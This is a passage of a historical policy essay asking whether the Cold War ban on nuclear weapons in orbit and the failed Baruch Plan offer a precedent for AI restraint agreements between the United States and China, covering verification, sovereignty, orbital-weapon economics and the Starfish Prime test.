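# Nuclear and space arms control as a precedent for AI agreements between rival powers

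## What does it mean for rivals to agree without a global authority?

In arms control, states that may one day fight each other agree to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. In 1963, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty made that commitment law in 1967. As far as is publicly known, no state has ever put one there. No world body owned the rockets, inspected the launches or could punish a government that cheated.

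### An argument from orbit to AI

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each government must be confident enough that the other is also holding back, even if neither trusts the other. Combined with the history, this reasoning suggests that rivals today could limit dangerous AI in the same way that two rivals kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, by bargaining with each other without a global authority. A global authority here means an international body that can bind, inspect or punish states without asking their consent each time.

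The argument rests on six premises:

1. The restraint is real. No state has stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, although at least one had some reason to want to.
2. Washington and Moscow reached it by bargaining, and nobody above them imposed it.
3. The bargain made a difference. Without it, at least one side would probably have gone further.
4. Each side could learn enough about the other's conduct to feel safe, without opening its own secrets.
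5. Both sides kept the agreement because they preferred it to a race, even though nobody could enforce it.
6. AI resembles a bomb in orbit in the respects that made all this possible.

Critics already dispute the comparison with AI. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons. It also predicts that China's Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed the rules, so that China could catch up while everyone else slowed down. Nuclear arms control is itself in doubt. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that a return to the old treaty-based approach is unlikely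 to work among three nuclear peers. The history may also be weaker evidence than it appears. If neither military much wanted bombs in orbit, the agreement between the two governments would explain very little of why they kept them out, even if both bargained in good faith.

Most proposals for limiting AI target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Developers produce them in large training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model using huge amounts of data. These chips are housed in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. Negotiators could cap training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes thresholds above which training would be monitored or prohibited.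 The institute concedes that large runs are only one source of rapid progress, and that better algorithms and hardware make a given capability easier to reach over time.

### Four things a state can give up

Sovereignty is a state's right to decide its own actions, including which limits it accepts and when it abandons them. An arms agreement can take four different things from a state, and governments have not valued them equally. Commentators often treat sovereignty as a single thing that a state either keeps or gives up. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, for instance, reads the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American scheme for the control of atomic energy, as a sign that countries resist giving up sovereignty.

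When a state agrees to limit a weapon, the most obvious thing it gives up is some freedom of action, meaning the ability to build, test or deploy that weapon. It may do so gladly if its rival does the same.

A government may be willing to give up a weapon but still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, because they would also see things unrelated to the agreement. How much a government must reveal depends largely on whether outsiders can detect a violation from a distance.

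A state that can withdraw from a treaty after a few months' notice has accepted its limits only for as long as they suit it, but the right to leave also makes signing less frightening. A state can lose this right in practice without any change in the law, for example if another body holds the materials it would need to resume the restricted activity.

Without a global authority, each party judges whether the other has broken the rules and decides how to respond. It may complain, commit a matching violation or withdraw. A global authority would have the final say on violations and might also choose the punishment.

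### Seven kinds of arrangement

Verification is how one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. Some methods need no cooperation. A state can watch others from outside with its own tools, such as satellites, radar and seismographs, which arms controllers call "national technical means". Other methods, such as factory visits, need the consent of the inspected state. The following table lists arrangements from weakest to strongest.

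| Arrangement | What a state gives up | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken restraint | Nothing formally; it can change course without a word | The absence of nuclear attacks in the Korean War |
| Parallel declarations | Some freedom of action; going back on its word is embarrassing | The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 |
| UN resolution | Some freedom of action, with all UN members as witnesses | The 1963 resolution on weapons in orbit |
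| Treaty checked by national technical means | Freedom of action, now in law; leaving takes formal notice | The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
| Treaty with mutual inspection | Some secrecy as well, towards the rival | Poland's Gomulka Proposals, 1964 (never adopted) |
| International inspectorate | Some secrecy towards an outside body, and part of the final say | The Latin American nuclear-free zone, 1967 |
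| Authority that owns the technology | Freedom of action, secrecy, the final say and, in practice, the right to leave | The Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) |

The two regional schemes in the table show that whether an agreement relies on a global authority can depend on who does the inspecting. The Gomulka Proposals would have frozen nuclear weapons in central Europe at their existing level, with representatives of NATO and the Warsaw Pact inspecting as equals. The Latin American treaty relies on the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with special inspections when somebody suspects a violation. Such an inspectorate is a global authority in a limited sense, because its staff do not have to negotiate each visit. The argument from orbit to AI therefore works only if one of the arrangements listed above this kind of inspectorate in the table is good enough. Some current proposals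 for a world AI body belong in the last two rows.

The table ranks arrangements by how much a government gives up, which is a poor guide to how well they work. *Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968), which began as contract work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, cites the view that a detailed statement of a country's own policy can carry real force, while a treaty guarantee may bind less than it appears to. The study also warns against waiting for a perfect inspection system, since machines fail and people make mistakes. Its test is whether verification adequately protects the parties' interests. By its account, the demand for verification had often prevented agreement, especially when it meant inspectors on the ground.

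### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed the strongest arrangement in the table less than a year after it dropped the first atomic bombs. In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the UN General Assembly set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission. It was to propose how to confine atomic energy to peaceful purposes, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and protect states that complied from those that did not.

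The American proposal grew out of the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer developed most of its ideas. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for later technologies such as AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain that the consultants assumed inspection would not be enough. An earlier and weaker American proposal, written by the science administrator Vannevar Bush in November 1945, had relied on UN inspections. The consultants instead wanted an international agency to own the raw materials and run every activity with a military use. The agency would spread its plants across many countries so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed. Historians at Los Alamos National Laboratory describe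 a scheme that relied more on openness and cooperation than on prompt punishment.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to present someone else's plan unchanged. He left more of the nuclear industry in private hands and made punishment for violations central to the plan.

Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, available in full as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security" and inspect and license the rest. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. It would also have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought that only the best-informed body in the field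 could recognise a secret weapons programme.

Ownership was also meant to make inspection easier. When nations run their own plants, an inspector has to work out what the operators intend. If only the Authority may lawfully run such plants, then any plant in national hands is itself a danger signal.

Baruch listed five offences that should bring swift and certain penalties:

- possessing or using a bomb illegally;
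- possessing or separating material fit for a bomb;
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence.

Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could block punishment in the Security Council. Baruch wanted an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He estimated that a state which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate would use up the time other states had to respond. He dismissed talk of "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolation.

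The speech contains no provision for withdrawal. Seizing the Authority's plants would be a crime, so a state that tried to leave with its nuclear industry would look much like a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would oversee compliance and the exchange of information. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed meeting at the end of July that the Security Council could also impose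 sanctions. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

The Soviet position on inspection then softened, at least in public. Documents from Stalin's files, obtained by the historian Sergey Radchenko, partly explain why. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned Moscow in October that it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system. By the end of the year Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make their own decisions by majority vote in appropriate cases, but he still insisted that any punishment be subject to a veto.

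On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission approved a report built on Baruch's principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Accounts from that day place the vote in the commission, not in the Security Council, where Zaidi and Dafoe put it. Kihss (1946) was too hopeful when he reported in the New York Herald Tribune, in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, that the veto over punishment was the only major point still in dispute. The cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) sent home on the evening of the vote records two further objections from Gromyko: that the report did not place control within the Security Council system, and that the weapons should be prohibited first.

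So the two governments were offering to give up different things. The Soviet Union proposed that all states surrender freedom of action at once, which would not have taken away anything it already had, and it intended to keep the final say. The United States wanted states to surrender secrecy and the final say first, and it would give up its own bombs at the end.

The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and in March 1947 the council asked for another report. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information, judges that the plan had already failed by then. The talks continued until 1948, when the United States proposed suspending the commission's work. According to the United Nations record of that debate, the Ukrainian Soviet delegate, Manuilsky, called the proposal an attempt to wreck the Assembly's resolutions against atomic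 weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan.

One cause was the order of the steps. Any transition to international control has to happen in stages, and each stage helps one side more than the other. Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials, from which Washington would have learned a great deal about the Soviet programme before the United States had given up anything comparable. The Americans could then have walked away, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, likewise complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and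 that the plan required it to show both at the start.

The quarrel over stages reflected what Zaidi and Dafoe call the transparency-security trade-off. Access that is good enough to prove compliance also reveals weaknesses that a rival could exploit. The Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence analysts and military planners, so the United States needed to know more than it could find out alone. But some American generals and commentators openly favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and military planners struggled to choose targets because they had so little intelligence. Inspectors' reports could have filled that gap. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied Washington without looking like a mortal threat to Moscow.

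It is also doubtful that either leadership wanted a deal. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet armies in Europe and expected their monopoly to last for years, because they thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up soon. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Soviet cables from late 1946 are consistent with Gromyko's view. They show Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, working carefully on wording, as one would expect whether they wanted a treaty or only a better public image.

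The veto took up much of the debate but may have been the least important issue. Wallace pointed out that once a treaty was in force, the other signatories could respond to a violation as they saw fit, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought Baruch's fixation on the veto was misplaced. If they were right, the clause abolishing it, the plan's most famous feature, did little to help enforcement and made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Dropping that clause would still have left the disputes over stages and access unresolved.

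Zaidi and Dafoe caution against drawing too much from one episode, and they note that historians know far less about the Soviet side than the American one. They list rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces as one of the changes that might have made agreement possible, because it would have made a symmetric bargain easier to find. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any limit would have affected the two sides unequally.

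Wainhouse and colleagues write that after 1955 negotiators shifted to partial measures that might slow the arms race in one area at a time. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) tentatively draws a similar lesson for AI, that a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The Baruch Plan's failure supports the doubt about a monopoly, but the collapse of the most ambitious scheme is no evidence that a modest one will hold. Trager (2022) is more pessimistic about the great powers, arguing in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that arms control in general does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful. The agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit bound the two most powerful states, so either it is an exception to Trager's rule or weapons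 in orbit were never worth much to them.

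## Why would anyone put a nuclear weapon in orbit?

In the late 1950s, military planners saw two possible uses for nuclear weapons in space. They could explode a bomb high above the atmosphere, where its radiation might disable enemy missiles and satellites. Or they could keep bombs in orbit on satellites and bring them down on targets in a war. Only the second use requires a weapon that stays in orbit, since a rocket can carry a bomb straight up to explode, as one did in every nuclear test in space.

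### Bombs on satellites

In 1957 a bomb on a satellite did not look obviously worse than the alternatives. No satellite had flown yet, and the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which throws a warhead in an arc from one continent to another, was still under development. The rocket engineer Krafft Ehricke wrote a memo that year weighing the options, according to The Space Review's *Satellite bombs, gliders, or ICBMs?* Within a few years both superpowers had ICBMs, so a bomb in orbit was worth building only if it did something that a missile could not do better or more cheaply.

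*National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963), a secret American assessment of what the Soviet Union might do, compared orbital weapons with ICBMs. An ICBM in its silo can be fired at its target at any time, but a satellite has to wait until its orbit brings it near the target. One orbit takes T = 2π√(a³/GM), where a is the distance from the Earth's centre and GM is a constant for the strength of the Earth's gravity. At an altitude of 200 km, a is about 6,570 km and T is about 88 minutes. In that time the Earth turns about 22 degrees east, so each orbit crosses the equator about 2,400 km west of the one before. The Earth's rotation carries a given city through the plane of the orbit about twice a day, and the satellite may be on the far side of the world when that happens.

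A government that wanted to choose when to strike would therefore need many satellites. The analysts imagined an advanced type that could hit targets several hundred miles to either side of its track. Even so, they calculated that the Soviet Union would need 80 to 200 in orbit to attack 10 to 25 American targets within an hour or two, or about eight per target.

Getting the bomb down was also hard. A bomb released from a satellite keeps orbiting alongside it, because both are moving at the same speed. To fall, it has to fire a rocket against its direction of travel. A shallow descent, a quarter of the way round the Earth, takes little fuel but is inaccurate. A steeper descent is more accurate, but the extra fuel would have forced Soviet designers to make the warhead about a third lighter. Exploding the bomb in orbit would have avoided the problem, but at an altitude of 185 km it would have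 caused almost no blast or fallout on the ground, and too little heat to start fires.

The analysts thought that existing Soviet technology would need at least a year of test flights before it could land half the warheads within 9 to 19 km of the target. That would be accurate enough to attack a city but not a hardened missile silo. The same rockets, used as ICBMs, could deliver at least as large an explosion with better accuracy and reliability.

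Satellites also wear out where nobody can service them. The analysts expected the first Soviet models to last about a week in the lowest orbits and several months in higher ones. Controllers would have to reach each satellite by radio at the right moment. For an attack from the north, the braking rocket would fire within sight of Soviet territory. An attack from the south would require controllers to set a timer on an earlier pass, because the rocket would fire out of sight. If they lost contact altogether, the satellite would eventually come down at an unpredictable point along its orbit. The analysts were almost certain that Soviet engineers would add devices to deactivate or destroy the warhead in that case.

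The table gives the analysts' costs, which they worked out at American prices because they had no figures in roubles.

| Weapons kept in orbit | What they could do | Cost to set up | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serve as a demonstration | About $50 million per satellite | $100 million or more |
| 5–10, with existing hardware | Hit large targets, after testing | About $1 billion | $0.5–1 billion |
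| 10–25, with new spacecraft | Hit chosen targets over several hours | $2.5–3.5 billion | $0.5–1.5 billion |
| 80–200, with advanced spacecraft | Hit 10–25 targets within an hour or two | $6–15 billion | $4–12 billion |

By comparison, the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union spent a total of $6–6.5 billion a year on long-range bombers, missiles and missile submarines, excluding research. Over five years, even the force of 10 to 25 orbital weapons would cost more than five times as much as the same number of large ICBMs in hardened silos.

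The analysts who made these estimates admitted that they had no direct evidence of Soviet plans and that Soviet leaders might judge the costs differently. But doubts about the weapon were much older than the agreement to ban it. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space policy, traces them to a 1946 study by the Douglas Aircraft Company, which described satellites mainly as tools for reconnaissance, weather forecasting and communications. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, forbade the Air Force even to include orbital bombing in its plans.

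The Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, argued in 1962 that technical progress could soon make orbital weapons competitive with missiles on land and in submarines. The cost argument against orbital weapons also depends on launch prices, which have since fallen a great deal. Szutar, an American lieutenant colonel writing in 2026, accepts that strike weapons in orbit have not been cost-effective so far, but lists cheap launches and better air defences among the reasons to reconsider them.

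### The case for the weapon

Supporters of bombardment satellites hoped mainly to surprise the enemy. American radars in Alaska, Greenland and England could give about fifteen minutes' warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. A bomb from orbit could approach from the south, which those radars did not cover. The Soviet Union later pursued this advantage with its fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), a missile that took an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit.

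According to the intelligence estimate, even 200 satellites in permanent orbit could destroy only about 25 targets in the first hour or two of a surprise attack, leaving most American forces able to retaliate. The Soviets could save money by storing the weapons on the ground and launching them in a crisis, but getting 10 to 25 of them into orbit would take a few days.

Some American writers wanted the satellites for the opposite purpose, to survive a Soviet attack. The journalist Frank Bristow argued that a president with weapons safe in space could take time to check an alarm before ordering a strike. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, thought that a few such satellites might make Khrushchev less confident of getting away with a surprise attack. He accused opponents of "intellectual laziness" for treating a ban as a test of good intentions. He compared them to a person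 who gives up smoking to prove his willpower, then refuses to start again after learning that smoking is healthy.

Schelling's argument is sound but incomplete. A weapon that makes surprise attack less tempting can make war less likely, but submarines and hardened silos could already survive a first strike, and the intelligence analysts expected satellites to be more vulnerable than ICBMs for the rest of the decade.

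Prestige was a better reason, at least for Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had damaged Soviet claims to military superiority. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* includes a scenario in which the Soviet Union restores its image by orbiting a bomb that seems to hang over everyone's head like a "sword of Damocles". Moscow might then offer to remove it if the United States gave up its observation satellites. One satellite would be enough for this, though the analysts thought its military value would be negligible. They put the chance of such a launch in 1963 or 1964 at less than even, because a launch would cause resentment abroad and might provoke a large American military programme in space.

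### Argus

Exploding bombs in space seemed more promising at first. In late 1957, Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, proposed using a nuclear explosion to surround the Earth with a shell of radiation that would damage incoming missiles.

*Operation Argus 1958* (Jones, Doyle and colleagues, 1982) explains what happens to the fast electrons that a nuclear explosion releases. Near the ground, air stops them within a few metres. Several hundred kilometres up, there is almost no air, and the Earth's magnetic field traps them. Each electron spirals along a field line towards one of the poles. The field grows stronger along the way, which tightens the spiral until the electron turns back towards the other pole. A typical electron makes the round trip about ten times a second while drifting eastward. Within a few hours, the electrons form a shell around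 the planet.

According to Christofilos's theory, a strong enough shell could disrupt radio and radar, damage the mechanisms that arm and trigger a warhead, and endanger astronauts. President Eisenhower approved a secret test, and the Navy had to hurry because a pause in nuclear testing seemed likely that autumn. In August and September 1958, a task force of nine ships and about 4,500 men fired three small bombs, of one to two kilotons each, to a height of about 480 km over the South Atlantic. *Operation Argus. Satellite measurements* reports that a satellite detected a new, well-defined radiation belt after each explosion.

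Argus confirmed that the electrons stayed trapped, but it could not show that they would stop a missile. The military effects Christofilos proposed required an explosion of perhaps several megatons, about a thousand times larger than the Argus explosions.

### Starfish Prime and the Soviet tests

The United States tried a much larger bomb four years later. Starfish Prime exploded with a force of 1.4 megatons, 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific, on 9 July 1962 Greenwich time (8 July in Hawaii). Crowds in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away, had gathered to watch the sky light up. On Oahu hundreds of streetlights went out, burglar alarms rang and telephone service failed. The cause was the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that drives sudden currents through wires.

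The Soviet Union had begun its own series of tests in October 1961 with two 1.2-kiloton bombs. It was developing a missile defence for Moscow that would use nuclear explosions to destroy incoming warheads, and its engineers needed to know whether the blasts would also cripple their own radars and interceptors. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union exploded two 300-kiloton bombs over Kazakhstan, close to the paths of two missiles launched minutes earlier. The electromagnetic pulse from the first, on 22 October, burned out about 560 km of Soviet telephone line and, Buono reports, started a fire that destroyed a power station.

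The electrons from Starfish Prime lasted far longer than the pulse. Stassinopoulos (2015), in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*, estimates that the explosion released about 10²⁹ electrons and made the inner radiation belt hundreds or thousands of times more intense in places. Johnston Island is close to the magnetic equator, so the electrons settled on magnetic field lines near the Earth, where they can persist for years. The Soviet bomb of 28 October exploded at a higher magnetic latitude, so most of its electrons ended up further out, where they disappear within weeks or months.

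### How many satellites did Starfish Prime damage?

The electrons did most of their harm to solar cells, which powered the satellites. The best evidence comes from Transit 4B, an American navigation satellite, and TRAAC, a research satellite launched with it, because both carried panels for measuring how solar cells aged in space. Wenaas (1978) reports in *Spacecraft Charging Effects on Satellites Following Starfish Event* that the cells lost about 17 per cent of their output in the 236 days before the explosion and another 22 per cent in the 25 days after it. Transit 4B stopped transmitting after 24 days and TRAAC after 36. Ariel, Britain's first satellite, ran short of power within 104 hours. In September the British science minister, Lord Hailsham, told the prime minister that Ariel was "badly wounded in his solar paddles" but "not quite dead". It failed in November.

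Published totals of the satellites damaged by Starfish Prime differ because researchers count different things. The most familiar figure, given by Porteous (2025) in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, is that the test damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The tables compiled by Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010) in *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* do not support that figure. Their text mentions at least eight damaged satellites and their table lists nine, but only four of the nine were in orbit on the day of the test: TRAAC, Transit 4B, Ariel and the solar observatory OSO-1. The other five were launched later and flew into the radiation. Stassinopoulos counts seven satellites lost within months.

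Wenaas reviewed the records satellite by satellite and was more cautious. He firmly attributed the early failures of TRAAC, Transit 4B and Ariel to the explosion, and thought solar-cell damage had probably shortened the lives of OSO-1 and Relay 1. He found no reports of radiation damage to Alouette or Anna 1B, two of the nine satellites on the later list.

Even Telstar, the communications satellite usually named as the most famous victim, is a disputed case. It was launched the day after the test, and its command system failed for good in February 1963. Conrad and colleagues regard radiation damage to its transistors as proven, while Wenaas thought the evidence inconclusive. The Soviet explosions also added radiation belts, which makes the cause of damage harder to establish for satellites still working in late October 1962. A defensible count is three satellites killed early, at least one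 more weakened, and perhaps five or six others that suffered some harm.

Most of the known damage was to satellites belonging to the United States, which had exploded the bomb. Of the nine satellites in the 2010 table, seven were American, one was British and one Canadian. Secrecy may have kept Soviet losses out of the record, and Buono includes the Soviet satellite Kosmos 5 among those affected. Soviet spacecraft may also have withstood the radiation better, because thick pressurised containers enclosed much of their electronics.

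The explosion also disrupted American plans. The Defense Department postponed the launch of Anna, a mapping satellite. In September President Kennedy discussed with his advisers the risk to the astronaut Walter Schirra, who was about to go into orbit, and the administration put off further high-altitude tests until after his flight. An Air Force spokesman said afterwards that the remaining radiation would have killed Schirra if he had flown above 640 km.

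In its 1962 tests, the United States never sent a missile through the radiation, so Christofilos's shield remained unproven. The tests did show that one bomb could disable satellites without a direct hit, and the Air Force went on to develop a nuclear-armed anti-satellite missile. But neither government could confine the lingering radiation to its rival's satellites, so both had a reason to stop such explosions, which the test ban of 1963 then prohibited.

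Anyone who used a nuclear anti-satellite weapon today, such as the one American officials suspect Russia of developing, would face the same problem. Porteous writes that about 90 per cent of satellites now fly in low orbits, and that most belong to companies that have chosen cheaper parts over expensive shielding. According to RAND's *The Effects of High Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non Military Satellites* (2025), protecting commercial satellites against a nuclear explosion would cost too much to be practical. Operators could launch replacements, but they would have to wait for the radiation to fade if the orbits they needed passed through the trapped electrons.

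## How did Washington and Moscow agree in 1963 to keep bombs out of orbit?

President Eisenhower proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit in 1960, three years before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to one. Porteous writes that he insisted on "appropriate verification" through the United Nations, which meant inspecting spacecraft. His officials considered the ban ready for negotiation. An outline of arms control measures that accompanies *Letter From Gates to Herter*, from Eisenhower's defence secretary to his secretary of state, lists the ban among the subjects for immediate talks, alongside a nuclear test ban and an inspection zone in Europe to guard against surprise attack.

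The United States would have given up little under the offer. It had no plans for nuclear weapons in space, according to a declassified history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which the Kennedy administration created in 1961 to work on such agreements. In return, the Soviet Union wanted to prohibit all military activity in space, and it would not agree on space unless the United States also gave up its military bases abroad.

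Both governments also treated the ban as one item in "general and complete disarmament", a plan to abolish most of the world's armed forces in stages. Each submitted its own version of the plan in 1962 to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. Soviet negotiators would let inspectors watch the destruction of weapons and visit declared factories, but they refused any search for hidden weapons or undeclared factories. The Americans considered such searches essential. One American official called the plan "pie-in-the-sky". A ban on bombs in orbit had no real chance as long as it depended on agreement on the rest of the plan.

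In the spring of 1962, Canada's foreign minister, Howard Green, proposed negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons in space as a separate agreement. He had not consulted Washington, and the proposal surprised the American negotiators.

### Kennedy's question

On 26 May 1962 Kennedy ordered a review of the American position in the space negotiations. His order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), or NSAM 156, told the State Department to form a committee with the Defense Department, the CIA, NASA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The order was mainly about spy satellites. Kennedy wanted a position that would let the United States work for disarmament without restricting American reconnaissance or exposing secret programmes.

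The order is dated more than six weeks before Starfish Prime exploded, so the bomb's damage to satellites cannot have prompted the review. Porteous, who dates the committee to March 1962, is therefore mistaken in describing the administration as grappling at the time with Soviet propaganda about Starfish Prime. Soviet writers were, however, already attacking the planned American tests that spring.

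Protecting the spy satellites remained the main concern in July. According to the State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), the policy recommended on 10 July was to insist that space was free to all, like the high seas, and to speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites instead of "reconnaissance" ones. The United States would refuse to declare the purpose or equipment of every satellite, or to open satellites to inspection before launch, except in some specific disarmament agreements. A ban on orbital weapons would remain part of the plan for general disarmament, along with advance notice and inspection of every launch. Washington could promise inspection under that plan at little risk because general disarmament was so unlikely.

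The NSAM 156 committee also recommended "firm opposition" to Green's idea of a separate ban, because the proposal did not provide for inspection. Porteous calls the recommendation unanimous and writes that Kennedy rejected it in a memo that July. According to Buono's *The Province of All Mankind*, however, Kennedy was ready to accept the advice but first asked whether the committee had considered a ban that each side would monitor with its own means. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official and the committee's executive secretary, answered that this option had not had a "full appraisal", and Kennedy ordered one. He wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a declaration without inspection "might be in our interest" if nothing better was possible, and asked whether the United States had to demand inspection in every area of disarmament.

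The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed such a declaration. They argued that it would hamper American military programmes in space, set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and give the Soviet Union time to develop an orbital weapon in secret without fear that the United States would overtake it. The CIA worried that Soviet negotiators would try to add a ban on spy satellites.

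ACDA argued that one side's orbital weapons would prompt the other to build countermeasures, which would lead to more weapons, and so on. It called this a "grim game" and thought neither side should start it.

While the officials argued, the administration made its restraint public. On 5 September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a White House-approved speech in South Bend, Indiana. The news digest *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons* quotes him as saying, "We have no program to place any weapons of mass destruction into orbit." He said that either country could put such weapons in orbit, but that doing so would not be a rational strategy for the foreseeable future. He could think of no greater stimulus to a Soviet effort than an American one. But if the Soviet Union went ahead anyway, he said, the United States would not hesitate to follow.

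Gilpatric's promise did not depend on a Soviet one, and he made it four weeks before Kennedy decided to seek an agreement. That decision came on 2 October 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 192, which Carl Kaysen, Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, signed for him (Kaysen, 1962). After reading the Joint Chiefs' comments, Kennedy approved the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's recommendations for a separate measure on outer space. He asked to hear about it before anyone put the proposal to the United Nations.

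Moscow turned the idea down when Adrian Fisher of ACDA raised it on 17 October 1962 with Gromyko, now Soviet foreign minister, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. They replied that the United States would also have to remove its bases from Europe and Asia. The Cuban missile crisis had just begun, though the public did not yet know it. Kennedy had already dropped the demand for inspection, so inspection alone cannot explain why the two governments took another year to agree.

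### Why neither side wanted inspectors

An inspector who looks inside a satellite for a bomb will also see its cameras. The same trade-off between transparency and security had troubled the Baruch Plan, but now the United States also had a great deal to hide. The government kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites, secret until 1992. Defense officials feared that foreign inspectors near American spacecraft would learn what the satellites could do. By October 1963 even the Joint Chiefs, who had complained about the precedent of a ban without inspection, opposed inspection in this case.

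Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep inspectors out. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors checking for nuclear tests "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspecting rockets raised the same fear, since he had spent years boasting about his missile forces, and the same industry built those missiles and Soviet space launchers.

Inspection would also have had to take place on the ground. Porteous reports that the United States might have been able to check some spacecraft before launch but could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. The Air Force later planned a non-nuclear interceptor, Program 922, to fly close to a satellite and examine it, perhaps with detectors for nuclear material. It never flew, because the Vietnam War changed the budget. There is no sign that the Soviet Union had anything better.

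Each government could see that the other had launched something, but not whether it carried a bomb. The United States therefore prepared for a violation it might not be able to prove. The NSAM 156 committee spent the spring of 1963 on contingency plans for Soviet bombs in space, and in August Kennedy gave top priority to Program 437, the Air Force's nuclear-armed anti-satellite missile. The protection it offered was crude, since crews needed 36 hours of tracking data before they could launch. ACDA itself had warned that an agreement "would not relieve us of the necessity of defensive precautions".

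### The test ban and its inspectors

In the same months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating over nuclear tests, and in those talks how much they could ban did depend on inspectors. Scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect a secret explosion. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But an underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so American negotiators wanted the right to send people to the site of some of the tremors that instruments could not identify.

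Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the usual American figure was 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Both sides moved several times:

| Date | American position on yearly inspections | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
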